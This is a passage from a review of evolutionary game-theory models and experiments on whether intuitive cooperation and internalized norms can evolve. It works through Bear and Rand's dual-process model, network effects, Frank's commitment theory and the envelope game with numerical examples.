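
Bear and Rand's model may still help explain human cooperation, though the title of Myrseth and Wollbrant's paper suggests it can't. The model isolates what selection does when the only reason to cooperate is that an interaction may have consequences. It leaves out Gintis's useful norms and Gavrilets and Richerson's competing groups, both of which can keep internalizers in a population. The extinction of altruists in the model shows that future consequences alone can't sustain them, but they could survive with some other advantage.

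That advantage might not need to be large. An altruist that never intends to defect can skip deliberation, so it does exactly as well as an intuitive cooperator. With b = 4, c = 1, d = 1 and error-free deliberation, it earns less than a dual-process cooperator by 0.08 per interaction at p = 0.6 and by 0.02 at p = 0.8. If partners preferred agents that helped without deliberating, treating them even slightly better could make up the difference. Agents in this model can't reward such behavior, because they can't see whether a partner has deliberated.

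## What changes when the cost of deliberation or the network changes

Bear and Rand's model assumes that the effort of deliberating is equally likely to be anything from 0 to d, that any two agents can meet, and that p stays the same whatever the agents do. Later models relax these assumptions. Other distributions of effort can produce agents that cooperate only after deliberating, and sparse networks can produce agents that cooperate without ever deliberating. Deliberation can also rise and fall in cycles if it changes the conditions that made it useful.

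### When most decisions take a similar amount of thought

*A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* traces the extinction of dual-process defectors in Bear and Rand's model to the uniform distribution of effort. In a seminar abstract on the same project, Jagau and van Veelen (2016) report that selection can favor dual-process defectors when the distribution is hump-shaped, like the normal distribution, so that most decisions take a moderate amount of effort.

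A small example, which is not theirs, shows why the shape matters. Both of these distributions have an average effort of 0.4:

| Effort of deliberating | Uniform | Hump-shaped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 37.5% of decisions | 10% of decisions |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 25% | 80% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 37.5% | 10% |

Let b = 4, c = 1 and p = 0.2, so that p(b − c) = 0.6. For a dual-process defector, deliberating is worth 0.6 times the chance that its partner also deliberates. Suppose everyone starts with a threshold of 0.5. Under the uniform distribution, partners deliberate 62.5% of the time, so the best threshold falls to 0.375 and keeps falling toward zero, as in Bear and Rand's model. Under the hump-shaped distribution, partners deliberate 90% of the time, so the best threshold rises to 0.54. It settles at 0.55, where agents deliberate in about 92% of their interactions.

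When effort is uniformly distributed, lowering the threshold by a tenth always reduces deliberation by a tenth, so nothing stops the decline. When the distribution has a hump, a threshold just above the hump can fall a little without reducing deliberation much, because few decisions take that much effort. But if everyone begins with a threshold below about 0.47, partners don't deliberate often enough to make that threshold worthwhile, and deliberation collapses too.

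Dual-process defectors can resist invasion in this example, but they would have trouble becoming established. They earn 0.16 per interaction against each other and lose 0.34 against intuitive defectors, who earn nothing either way, so intuitive defection is risk-dominant. Deliberation has to be easier for that to change. If deliberating reduced the payoff by 0.1 to 0.3 in 80% of decisions, by less in 10%, and by 0.3 to 0.8 in the other 10%, dual-process defectors would earn 0.36 against each other and lose 0.19 against intuitive defectors, which would make them risk-dominant.

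A higher p reverses the result. With the original hump, dual-process defectors are an equilibrium only when p is between about 0.19 and 0.25. Below that range, repeated games are too rare to be worth looking for, and above it, cooperating is the better default. Within the range, these agents cooperate only after checking that the game is repeated, which is close to calculated compliance.

The shape of the distribution also affects how often dual-process cooperators deliberate. Their threshold is still c(1 − p), and they deliberate only when doing so takes less effort than that. At p = 0.8, the threshold is 0.2, so they deliberate in 25% of interactions under the uniform distribution and about 7% under the hump-shaped one. If deliberating always took more effort than 0.2, they would never do it and would cooperate in every game.

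### Waiting instead of thinking

Bear and Rand treat a repeated game as a single choice. When Jagau and van Veelen split it into rounds, they found "waiting" equilibria, in which agents wait to see whether a game is repeated instead of deliberating about it. For example, an agent could defect in the first round and start cooperating if there is a second.

Suppose b = 3 and c = 1 in each round and a repeated game lasts five rounds. Two agents who wait in this way earn 8 each, while two who cooperate from the start earn 10 each. But an agent who cooperates immediately with a waiting partner gives up 1 in the first round and gets nothing in return. Deliberating doesn't help either, because the partner will defect in the first round even if the game is repeated. So everyone keeps waiting, and nobody cooperates in one-shot games.

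This works only if partners overlook the first defection, as they would for the hesitant agents in McNally and Tanner's objection to Delton and colleagues. If one defection ended the relationship, an agent that waited would lose all the relationship's benefits, and finding out in advance would be valuable again. Jagau and van Veelen also considered partners who can see whether an agent deliberates, which can give the agent a strategic reason not to deliberate.

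### Fewer neighbors

Mosleh and Rand (2018), in *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, placed 100 agents in a ring. Each agent played only with its k nearest neighbors, and k ranged from 2 to 40. At the end of each generation, one randomly chosen agent copied a neighbor, usually a successful one, or occasionally adopted a random strategy. The payoffs were b = 4 and c = 1, and the effort of deliberating varied uniformly between 0 and 1.

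When agents had many neighbors, the results matched those for populations that mix freely. With fewer neighbors, intuitive cooperation took over at a lower p, and agents were willing to spend less effort on deliberation. Three other kinds of network, in which some agents had more neighbors than others, gave very similar results. Mosleh and Rand conclude that the number of connections matters much more than how they are arranged.

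They attribute the effect to clustering. Because agents copy their neighbors, agents with few neighbors tend to be surrounded by others like themselves. Cooperators then receive more of the benefits of cooperation, even in one-shot games. Deliberating to defect becomes less useful, because an agent that does so is likely to meet others doing the same.

A rough calculation makes this more precise. Let r be the extra chance, beyond what random pairing would give, that an agent's partner has the same strategy. An agent that deliberates slightly more often saves c each time it defects in a one-shot game, but it loses b in a fraction r of cases because its partner defects more often too. The best threshold is therefore

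T = (c − rb)(1 − p)

Taking r to be 1/k, which agrees with the limit that Mosleh and Rand give, the thresholds at p = 0.6 are:

| Neighbors (k) | r | Threshold T | Cooperation in one-shot games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population, mixing freely | 0 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.36 | 64% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 68% |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 100% |

Clustering also makes it easier for cooperation to become established. Agents that always cooperate become risk-dominant over intuitive defectors at a p of 0.4 with random pairing, but at about 0.23 when r is 0.125.

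When the number of neighbors, k, is less than b/c, selection favors unconditional cooperation at every value of p, even if no game is ever repeated. With b = 4 and c = 1, k must be below four. This result is stronger than the one for error-prone deliberation, where agents always cooperate because checking is too risky. Here, deliberation is perfectly accurate, and even an agent that knew a game was one-shot would spread its strategy faster by cooperating.

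That nearly answers Myrseth and Wollbrant's objection that altruists who deliberate and help anyway could not survive. But as with error-prone deliberation, selection has little effect on a response that agents rarely use. In the simulations, as deliberation became rare, the chance of cooperating after recognizing a one-shot game drifted toward one half, whereas an internalizer would cooperate every time.

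Real networks may not have the same effect. Mosleh and Rand gave every pair of agents the same p, but they note that people in close-knit communities are more likely to face later consequences. Dense connections might therefore raise p while reducing clustering. Experiments with people have often found that network structure makes little difference to cooperation, although Mosleh and Rand cite one in which it helped when the theory's conditions were met.

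### When agents learn from their own payoffs

The benefit of having few neighbors also depends on how agents learn. Mastrandrea, Boncinelli and Bilancini (2023), in *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning*, kept Mosleh and Rand's games and networks but had agents learn from their own payoffs instead of copying one another. After each round, an agent compared the average payoffs of its choices in that round and raised or lowered its probability of cooperating by 0.1, depending on which choice had earned more. It adjusted its deliberation threshold similarly. Five percent of the time, an agent adjusted in the wrong direction.

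Dual-process cooperation still replaced intuitive defection as p rose, but the effect of the network reversed. Agents with fewer neighbors needed a higher p to start cooperating by intuition, and those with only two neighbors needed a p above 0.5. The highest thresholds for deliberation were about twice those in Mosleh and Rand's simulations at almost every p.

Mastrandrea and colleagues leave the reason for future research. One likely factor is that agents that learn only from their own payoffs don't copy others, and copying creates the clusters that protect cooperators. Having few neighbors may also slow learning, because an agent adjusts its intuitive response only after rounds in which it has both cooperated and defected by intuition, and with two neighbors it rarely has much to compare.

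### When deliberators change their surroundings

The models of cooperation above hold p fixed. In another group of models, deliberation affects the conditions that make it worthwhile. The agents in these models decide how to use resources and have no norms to follow, but the models are still relevant because they show that a way of making decisions can stop being the best one as a result of its own success.

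Tomlin, Rand and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution and devolution of cognitive control*, simulated agents that forage for food. An agent acting automatically immediately eats all the food it finds. An agent that deliberates works out how much to eat and how much to store, which keeps its energy higher on average. But if an agent acting automatically and one that is deliberating reach the same food together, the automatic one gets it. Each agent inherits a probability of deliberating, which starts at zero and can change by mutation.

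When well-fed populations could grow, small ones often evolved to deliberate because they faced little competition. They then ate better and grew, which led to more contests over food and a return to automatic behavior. When only very well-fed populations could maintain their size, small ones died out before deliberation could spread, while large ones survived long enough to evolve almost complete reliance on it.

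Tomlin and colleagues also let deliberation enrich the environment, as new technology might. Plentiful food made planning less useful, so automatic agents spread, the environment deteriorated, and deliberation became useful again. These cycles continued indefinitely only if the environment started out neither too poor nor too rich. In very poor environments, agents never had enough spare energy to improve anything, and in very rich ones, deliberation never spread. The results stayed much the same as long as automatic agents won more than half the contests for food.

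Toupo, Strogatz and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary game dynamics of controlled and automatic decision-making*, reduced the problem to a replicator equation with two types, one that always deliberates and one that never does. In an unchanging environment, the population did not cycle between them. Deliberators won where food was scarce and speed gave little advantage, and automatic agents won where food was plentiful and speed gave a large one. When deliberators made food more plentiful or competition fiercer, cycles appeared, but only if these effects were delayed long enough. With shorter delays, the population settled, often into a stable mixture.

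Rand, Tomlin and colleagues (2017), in *Cyclical population dynamics of automatic versus controlled processing*, removed the details of foraging altogether. In their simplest model, a share x of agents deliberate. Using different letters from theirs to avoid confusion with c and p above, the two types have these fitnesses:

- deliberators: 1 − E − H(1 − x)
- automatic agents: 1 − A

E is the fixed effort of deliberating, H is the harm that automatic agents do to deliberators, for example by getting to resources first, and A is what automatic agents lose by being inflexible. As deliberators become more common, they make the world easier to live in, so A moves toward 1 − x, with a delay τ:

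dA/dt = (1 − x − A)/τ

If E + H is more than 1, deliberators can't spread even in the harshest environment. Otherwise, the two types do equally well when x = (1 − E − H)/(1 − H). The population settles at this mixture if the delay is short, but cycles around it if the delay exceeds

τ* = (1 − H)²/[EH(1 − E − H)]

With E = 0.5 and H = 0.15, the population balances at 41% deliberators, and cycles begin when the delay exceeds about 27.5 time units. Rand and colleagues illustrate the model with a delay of 50. Deliberators multiply in a harsh world, and because their improvements arrive late, they keep multiplying past the balance point. Once life is easy, deliberating is no longer worth the effort, and automatic agents replace them. The improvements then decay, average fitness falls sharply, and the cycle starts again.

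The harm H matters as much as the delay. It makes deliberation more advantageous as deliberation becomes more common, which pushes the population away from the balance point. Halving H to 0.075 raises the critical delay to about 54, so a delay of 50 would no longer produce cycles. If automatic agents do no harm to deliberators, or even benefit them, this version of the model has no cycles, although Rand and colleagues found that another version can have them.

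Rand and colleagues suggest that such cycles might help explain why some technologically advanced societies collapsed, but they call the historical evidence "at best suggestive". Applying the idea to norms is also speculative. If people who cooperate without thinking gradually stopped monitoring one another, p would fall, and checking whether it was safe to defect would become more worthwhile. None of these models includes that feedback, and a delay in the feedback might not be enough on its own to produce cycles.

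Networks can weaken the swings. Mosleh, Kyker and colleagues (2020), in *Globalization and the rise and fall of cognitive control*, put a version of the 2017 model on a ring. When agents learned only from their neighbors, they formed communities with different levels of deliberation. These levels rose and fell at different times, which partly evened out the average. New strategies also spread more slowly, so swings of the same size required a longer delay. When agents could learn from anyone, deliberation rose and fell across the whole population at once, leaving fewer groups of deliberators from which it could spread again after a crash.

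## When others can see motives or calculation

In Bear and Rand's model, agents cannot see whether a partner stopped to think before helping, so they cannot reward one who didn't. Outside the model, people do notice. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, give the example of asking colleagues to proofread a paper. A colleague who agrees at once makes a better impression than one who first asks how many pages it has. If people choose partners this way, an internalizer can benefit from its motives before anyone has a chance to cheat. How much it benefits depends on what others can observe and how easily a calculator can fake it.

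### A conscience that others can notice

*Passions within Reason* (Frank, 1988) describes a man called Jones, who owns a $200 leather briefcase that Smith wants to steal. Jones could go to court to get the briefcase back and have Smith jailed for 60 days, but he would lose $300 in earnings that day. He is also about to move to a distant city, so he has no need to deter future thieves. If Smith knows that Jones cares only about money, he can safely take the briefcase. But if he knows that Jones would be angry enough to give up a day's pay, or even a week's, to see him punished, he leaves it alone, and Jones keeps the briefcase without losing any earnings.

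Frank calls this a commitment problem because Jones can protect himself only by being bound to do something that would later be against his interests. Honesty can work the same way. Frank (1987) points out in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that a blush may give away a lie, but being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage where trust matters. Such dispositions are useful only if other people can notice them.

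A trust game shows how reliable the signs need to be. In a version from *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, an investor can keep 3 euros or send them to a trustee. If sent, the money doubles to 6 euros, and the trustee decides how much to return. A trustee who returns 4 keeps 2. A trustee who cares only about money keeps all 6, so an investor who expects this sends nothing, and the trustee gets nothing.

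Now suppose, for illustration, that 90% of trustees with a conscience show some sign of it, such as an open expression, but so do 20% of opportunists. If investors send money only when they see the sign, trustees with a conscience earn 1.8 on average and opportunists earn 1.2, even though opportunists earn three times as much each time an investor trusts them.

Investors have reason to act on the sign only if a trustee who shows it is at least 75% likely to return their money. With these percentages, that requires at least 40% of all trustees to have a conscience. Below that share, investors keep their money and a conscience brings no advantage. Above 96%, it makes sense to trust everyone, with or without the sign, and opportunists then earn 6 while trustees with a conscience earn 2. Selection therefore moves the share of trustees with a conscience toward 96% from any starting point above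 40%, but never eliminates opportunists.

### What checking costs

In the trust game, investors saw the sign for free. *Explaining Tastes*, a teaching manual for a chapter of Frank's economics textbook, describes a case where people must pay to find out whom they are dealing with. Two cooperators earn 6 each, and two defectors earn 4 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector earns 8 and the cooperator earns nothing. A cooperator can pay 1 for goggles that reveal who else is a cooperator.

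A cooperator with goggles deals only with other cooperators and earns 5. Without goggles, it earns 6x on average, where x is the share of cooperators in the population. The two amounts are equal when x is 5/6.

- Below 5/6, cooperators buy goggles. Defectors can then deal only with one another and earn 4, so cooperators become more common.
- Above 5/6, cooperators save the money and take their chances. Defectors then earn more than 7.3, so they become more common.

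The population settles at five cooperators for every defector. If two defectors earned 5.5 each instead of 4, cooperators would die out, because even with goggles they would earn only 5.

The same calculation works for the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Let g be the cost of checking a partner. A cooperator who checks earns b − c − g, and one who doesn't earns xb − c. These are equal when the share of defectors, 1 − x, is

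g/b

With b = 4 and c = 1, defectors make up 2.5% of the population if checking costs 0.1, 10% if it costs 0.4 and 50% if it costs 2. If checking costs more than b − c (3 here), a cooperator who checks earns less than defectors earn from one another, and cooperation collapses.

Opportunists survive because honest people stop checking for them once they are rare. In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Frank imagines an extreme case in which every defector is born with a letter D on the forehead. Checking would then take no effort, and defectors would die out.

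### Copying the signs

Opportunists benefit from looking honest. In the trust game above, they earn as much as honest trustees (1.8) once 30% of opportunists show the sign. If they show it as often as honest trustees do, they earn 5.4. They then spread until investors no longer trust anyone, and a conscience loses its advantage.

The original model rules this out by assumption. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* (Koliofotis, 2021) explains that the model contains only cooperators with one kind of marker and defectors with another. If defectors can carry the cooperators' marker, they drive cooperation to extinction. Biologists know this as the green-beard problem, after Richard Dawkins's example of a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them kind to others who have one. A mutant that has the beard but isn't kind receives help without giving any.

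Koliofotis defends Frank's idea by treating the emotion as the trait that evolves. If sympathy causes both the kind act and the facial expression, a mutation that removes sympathy removes both, so a mutant would not end up with the expression without the kind act.

This works against mutations that remove the emotion altogether. But a mutation might only weaken the link between the feeling and the act, so that people still felt and showed sympathy but acted on it a little less when a lot was at stake. Koliofotis considers a similar objection, that expression and cooperation might have separate mechanisms, and replies that evolution usually modifies existing structures, so the two probably share parts. How much they overlap is an empirical question.

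*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* accepts that a mutant who only seemed committed could have an advantage. It sets the problem aside because people do reject unfair offers and return money to those who trust them, which suggests that commitment somehow evolved anyway. That inference is only as strong as the case against other explanations, such as Delton and colleagues' argument that people treat one-shot encounters as if they might be repeated. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* counters that people in experiments distinguish quite accurately between games that are likely to continue and games that are not.

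Direct evidence is less favorable to Frank. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher's *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005) reports that people in experiments can predict better than chance whether others will cooperate, but that selfish players still earn more than conditional cooperators. This is a serious challenge by Frank's own standard. His *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (2005) says economists should add a taste to their models only if it plausibly doesn't hamper people in competing for resources. However, strangers in a laboratory may be harder to read than friends or colleagues.

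### How much partners need to see

Economists have also studied visible motives without assuming any particular sign of them. *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, models agents who choose what they prefer, but whose material payoffs determine how fast their preferences spread. It covers cases where paired agents always, sometimes or never observe each other's preferences.

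| How often agents observe preferences | What can be stable |
|---|---|
| Always | Only efficient outcomes, in which agents earn as much as they could by all acting the same way |
| Never | Only Nash equilibria of the material game, including every strict one |
| Almost always or almost never | Mostly the same as above, but even a slight chance of observation can destabilize an inefficient strict equilibrium |

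The result for the intermediate cases applies to outcomes in which agents don't randomize between actions.

The one-shot prisoner's dilemma with b = 4 and c = 1 helps explain these results. Suppose everyone defects and earns nothing. Some mutants appear who like to cooperate with a cooperator but hate to be exploited. If preferences are fully visible, these mutants cooperate with one another and earn 3 each. They defect against everyone else, so they lose nothing, and they take over. A selfish newcomer would then do badly, because everyone would recognize it and defect.

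When agents cannot see each other's preferences, a selfish agent among cooperators earns 4 while the cooperators earn 3, so selection removes any preference that leads to cooperation in one-shot games. A preference can survive only if the agents who hold it act as a successful selfish agent would.

Between these extremes, an agent recognizes its partner's preferences with probability q. Mutants who cooperate only when they recognize their own kind earn 3q on average when paired with each other. That is more than defectors earn whenever q is above zero, so even slight visibility can undermine universal defection.

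More visibility is needed to sustain full cooperation. Suppose that everyone cooperates unless they recognize their partner as selfish. A selfish agent then earns 4 each time it escapes recognition, or 4(1 − q) on average, compared with 3 for the others. Cooperation resists it when

q > c/b

which is 25% here. This is the ratio that p has to exceed in Bear and Rand's model, but here the possibility of recognition makes cooperation worthwhile even in a one-shot game.

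These agents have internalized a conditional norm. They cooperate with their own kind even though defecting would earn them 1 more and nobody could respond. Agents that cooperated with everybody would do equally well as long as no selfish agents were around, so they could become more common by chance, which would make the population easier to exploit. Selfish agents can return once unconditional cooperators exceed 75% of the population if agents always recognize one another's preferences, or 50% if they recognize them half the time.

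### When agents can learn to deceive

In these calculations, selfish agents could do nothing to avoid recognition. Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin's *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2019) lets skill at deception evolve along with preferences. More sophisticated agents give up some fitness for this skill. In some encounters, they can hide their preferences and intentions from less sophisticated partners. In the others, both agents see each other's preferences.

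Heller and Mohlin found that even then, with minor exceptions, only efficient outcomes can be stable. Under further mild assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable when an agent's gain from deviating is less than the effective cost of deception.

To see what the effective cost means, suppose that an agent in the one-shot game pays m per encounter for a skill that deceives its partner in a share s of encounters. It defects when the deception works, which earns it an extra c, and cooperates when its partner sees through it. Its average gain is sc − m, so deception fails to pay when

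m/s > c

If c is 1 and the skill costs 0.3, cooperation is safe when the skill works one time in five, because the effective cost is 1.5. If the skill works half the time, the effective cost falls to 0.6 and deceivers can invade.

Transparency therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but the temptation matters as much as the skill. If c rises to 2, an effective cost of 1.5 is no longer enough. Someone who is reliably honest when little is at stake may therefore be a bad partner when the stakes are high.

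### The envelope game

Hoffman and colleagues study the problem a partner faces when temptations vary in this way. Their agents can see only whether someone stops to find out how tempting it would be to defect, not that person's character.

In each round of the game, player 1 receives an envelope that contains the payoff from defecting. The payoff is c_l with probability r and a larger amount, c_h, otherwise. Player 1 chooses whether to open the envelope, then cooperates or defects. The partner sees both choices and decides whether to end the game. If the partner continues, there is another round with probability w.

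When player 1 cooperates, it earns a and the partner earns b. Defecting earns player 1 more than a, even when the temptation is low, and leaves the partner with a negative payoff, d.

Suppose that the partner ends the game whenever player 1 looks or defects. A player who always cooperates without looking then earns a in each round, or a + wa + w²a + ..., which adds up to a/(1 − w). If player 1 looks, the relationship is over, so it may as well defect whatever the envelope contains. On average, this earns r·c_l + (1 − r)·c_h. Cooperating without looking is therefore an equilibrium when

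r·c_l + (1 − r)·c_h ≤ a/(1 − w)

Now suppose that the partner ends the game only after a defection. Player 1 can look without penalty, so it will sometimes know that the temptation is high. To cooperate even then, it must value the relationship at least as much as the largest temptation:

c_h ≤ a/(1 − w)

If a/(1 − w) lies between the average temptation and the largest one, cooperation can survive only without looking.

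For example, let a = 1, w = 0.8, r = 0.7, c_l = 2 and c_h = 10. The relationship is worth 1/0.2 = 5 to player 1. The average temptation is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4, so player 1 does better by cooperating if they don't look. If they look and find a temptation of 10, they do better by defecting.

The partner must also prefer no relationship to one with a fair-weather cooperator, who cooperates only when the temptation is low. If b = 1 and d = −3, such a player gives the partner 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−3) = −0.2 per round on average, so the partner should leave. The full payoffs, with player 1's first, are:

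| Player 1's strategy | Partner ends if player 1 looks or defects | Partner ends only if player 1 defects | Partner always ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate without looking | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Look, but always cooperate | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Look, and cooperate only if temptation is low | 3.7, −0.2 | 8.4, −0.45 | 3.7, −0.2 |
| Always defect | 4.4, −3 | 4.4, −3 | 4.4, −3 |

If the partner objects only to defection, player 1 does best by looking and waiting for a large temptation before defecting, which earns it 8.4. If the partner objects to looking, player 1 does best by leaving the envelope closed. There is also an equilibrium in which player 1 always defects and the partner always leaves.

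With these payoffs, looking matters only when r is between 62.5% and 75%. Below that range, the average temptation is too high for cooperation without looking. Above it, the partner gains even from a fair-weather cooperator and has no reason to object to looking. If defection does more harm, with d = −9, the upper limit rises to 90%. At r = 70%, cooperation requires relationships that last at least 4.4 rounds on average. Once they last ten rounds, player 1 would cooperate even after finding the largest temptation.

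People should therefore care whether others are principled mainly where large temptations are occasional and betrayal is harmful. It matters little whether a business partner is calculating if they would never gain enough from one betrayal to risk a valuable partnership. By contrast, Yoeli suggests in the Harvard Gazette's *Playing the 'envelope game'* that customers who have already handed over their data should care whether a company is principled if its temptation to misuse the data varies a lot over time.

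Agents don't have to work any of this out for themselves. Hoffman and colleagues used the replicator equation for two populations, one for each role, and started from 10,000 random mixtures at each of 50 values of a. Depending on the payoffs and the starting mixture, the populations settled in one of three states:

- Player 1s always defected, and nearly all partners always left.
- Player 1s cooperated without looking, and enough partners left when someone looked.
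- Some player 1s looked and others didn't, but all cooperated, and partners left only after a defection. This happened where the relationship was worth more than the largest temptation.

In the second state, nobody looks, so partners who object to looking earn the same as those who don't, and their shares can drift. In the example above, fair-weather cooperators can invade if fewer than about 72% of partners object. Hoffman and colleagues answer that if there is even a small chance that player 1 will look, partners do better by paying attention to whether player 1 looks. Occasional lookers therefore help to keep enough partners objecting to make looking unprofitable.

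The model may also explain why some societies treat certain questions as off limits. Someone who would consider selling their child shows they are willing to weigh the child against money, even if they decide not to sell. But Hoffman and colleagues argue that laws against such trade-offs can be bad for society, because people who support the laws gain trust while others are harmed. In the Harvard Gazette, Yoeli applies this to bans on selling organs, which he says let voters and policymakers appear trustworthy while harming people who need a kidney.

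But principled people don't have to ignore every consequence. Voters may want a politician to consider the likely deaths before starting a war, but not the likely effect on the next election. In the model, selection favors ignoring one's own gains from breaking a norm, but not ignoring the harm that keeping it might do to others.

### Not checking who is watching

An envelope could also reveal whether anyone will be able to respond to a defection. Hoffman and colleagues consider a variant in which the chance that the interaction continues differs from round to round, and player 1 learns that chance by looking in the envelope. They suggest that people may have learned or evolved not to consider who is watching, so that others can count on them to cooperate even when nobody is watching.

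In a simplified version, cooperating earns player 1 a payoff of 1 per round and defecting earns 2. In a share p = 0.8 of rounds, the relationship continues with probability 0.9 if the partner agrees. Any other round is certain to be the last. Player 1 can check which kind of round it is, but the partner will notice.

If player 1 cooperates without checking, it earns 1/(1 − 0.8 × 0.9), or about 3.6, over the relationship. If the partner tolerated checking, player 1 could save its defection for the last round and earn about 4.3. But if the partner gains 1 from cooperation and loses 5 from defection, it would average 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 per round with a player who does this. The partner therefore leaves as soon as it sees player 1 check. Player 1 then has no reason to cooperate in any round if it checks, so it earns only 2.

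Unlike in the original game, longer relationships would not make checking harmless, because some rounds would still be the last. A player who knew that a round was the last would always earn more by defecting in it.

If partners avoid agents they see deliberating, dual-process cooperators can easily lose more than their small advantage over intuitive cooperators in Bear and Rand's model. An agent may therefore do best by never deliberating, even when deliberation is accurate and takes no effort.

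Hoffman and colleagues derive predictions that saving effort alone doesn't explain. They predict that decisions to cooperate will be more intuitive than other decisions that usually turn out well, and that people will trust intuitive cooperators more than reflective ones, which psychologists have begun to test. They also predict that people will feel it is wrong to take into account that an encounter is one-shot.

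### Looking in a one-shot game

The envelope game relies on a continuing relationship and has several equilibria. Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, remove both features by letting the partner choose earlier. Player 1 first decides whether to look. The partner sees this decision and either leaves, which gives both players nothing, or stays and lets player 1 choose whether to cooperate.

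Here, cooperating is in player 1's own interest when temptation is low, so c_l < a < c_h. The partner's loss from defection may also depend on the temptation. Let d_h be the partner's payoff when player 1 defects under high temptation.

The solution comes from working backward. A player who has looked will cooperate only when the temptation is low. The partner accepts such a player if rb + (1 − r)d_h is at least zero. A player who hasn't looked will cooperate if a is at least as large as the average temptation. This gives three outcomes:

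| Chance of low temptation | What happens |
|---|---|
| r < (c_h − a)/(c_h − c_l) | The partner leaves |
| Between the two limits | Player 1 cooperates without looking |
| r ≥ −d_h/(b − d_h) | Player 1 looks and cooperates only if temptation is low |

Hilbe and colleagues simulated two populations of 100 agents who mostly copied more successful members of their own population. They set a = b = 4, c_l = 1, c_h = 5 and d_h = −10, which puts the limits on r at 0.25 and about 0.71. At the start, every player 1 defected without looking and every partner left. At r = 0.1, partners continued to leave. At r = 0.4, player 1s soon learned to cooperate without looking and partners learned to stay. At r = 0.8, player 1s looked, partners tolerated it, and about 80% of games ended in cooperation.

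Cooperation was therefore most common at intermediate values of r, not when temptation was rarest. Rarer temptations can reduce cooperation because partners become willing to accept opportunists.

The outcome also depends on whether the strongest temptations do the most harm. In these simulations, the partner lost 10 under high temptation and 2 under low temptation. Reversing these losses would lower the upper limit from 0.71 to 0.33, so partners would insist on not looking only within a narrow range. The simulations matched the equilibrium analysis only when selection was strong enough to overcome random changes in strategy.

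The one-shot version also answers an objection to the repeated game, where the equilibrium assumes that a player who has looked will defect from then on, even when the temptation is low. In the one-shot version, a player who looks would still cooperate when the temptation is low, but the partner leaves because cooperating only then is not good enough.

### If people can hide that they looked

Frank's theory and the envelope game depend on different limits to deception. Frank's theory requires that opportunists cannot copy the signs of a commitment and then break it. Critics object that someone could evolve to be sincerely in love today and leave tomorrow. Hilbe and colleagues explain that the envelope game requires only that agents cannot look secretly.

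Hoffman and colleagues argue that this weaker requirement is more realistic. Deliberation slows people's responses, enlarges their pupils, raises their heart rate and sometimes makes them blush or stammer. People also reveal an interest in what they stand to lose by asking about it. Suggesting a prenuptial agreement, for example, can damage a relationship. But someone can look up a price or consider an offer in private, and slow answers have many innocent causes.

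Partners don't have to notice every look. In the repeated example with a temptation of 2 or 10, suppose that they notice a look with probability v. A fair-weather cooperator then earns

3.7/[1 − 0.56(1 − v)]

where 3.7 is its average payoff per round and 0.56 is the chance that it cooperates and the game could continue. This exceeds the 5 earned without looking if v is below about 54%. In the one-shot simulations at r = 0.4, the limit is only about 13%, because high temptation earns player 1 just 1 more than cooperating. The larger the occasional temptation is relative to the payoff from cooperating, the harder it must be to look in secret.

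Even if looking is always visible, agents in these models don't need to value the norm to cooperate. In the one-shot game at r = 0.4, a player who hasn't looked cooperates because cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 3.4 on average. If the player learned by accident that the temptation was high, it would defect, while an internalizer would still cooperate. Without such accidents the two behave identically, so selection on looking cannot favor one over the other.

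The difference would matter to partners if player 1 sometimes learned the temptation by accident. Suppose this happens in 10% of games, without player 1 looking and after the partner has decided to stay. A calculator who never looks is then worth about 3.2 to the partner on average, and an internalizer is worth 4. Partners would prefer the internalizer if they could tell the two apart, but they would need to see what player 1 values, as in Frank's theory, and not just whether player 1 looked.

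## Experiments on intuition and cooperation in people

Bear and Rand's model predicts that people in a one-shot game will cooperate when they have no time to think and defect when they think it over. Researchers have tested this mainly by hurrying some participants and slowing others down. Early experiments supported the prediction, but the difference shrank to a few percentage points as samples grew. Better evidence about internalization comes from what people do after they have had time to think, and from situations where nobody can check what they did.

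### Learning to cooperate by default

Before the model was developed, Rand, Greene and Nowak reported ten studies of economic games in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012) and found that people who decided faster were more cooperative. Rand and his colleagues later explained this with the *social heuristics hypothesis*. As Rand and Kraft-Todd describe it in *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality* (2014), people turn the strategies that work in daily life into automatic responses. Cooperation usually works because other people return favors, pass on reputations and punish free riders. In an unfamiliar situation, people try the automatic response first, then adjust their behavior by deliberating.

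This is the reasoning behind Bear and Rand's model, except that people learn the default during their own lives. The hypothesis therefore predicts that people who can't trust those around them, or who have played many anonymous games, will have no cooperative intuition for a deadline to reveal.

### Ten seconds to decide

The best-known of the 2012 experiments used a *public goods game*, which is a prisoner's dilemma for more than two players. Four people each receive $4 and decide how much to put into a common project. The experimenter doubles the total and splits it equally, so each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the contributor. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with $8. If one person contributes nothing and the others contribute everything, the free rider ends up with $10 and the others with $6.

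Some participants had to decide within ten seconds, and others had to wait at least ten seconds before deciding. Among college students who kept to these limits, those under time pressure contributed 15.3 percentage points more of their money, according to the *Registered Replication Report* by Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017). But about half of the participants under time pressure answered too late. With everyone included, the difference was 8.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.8 to 19.

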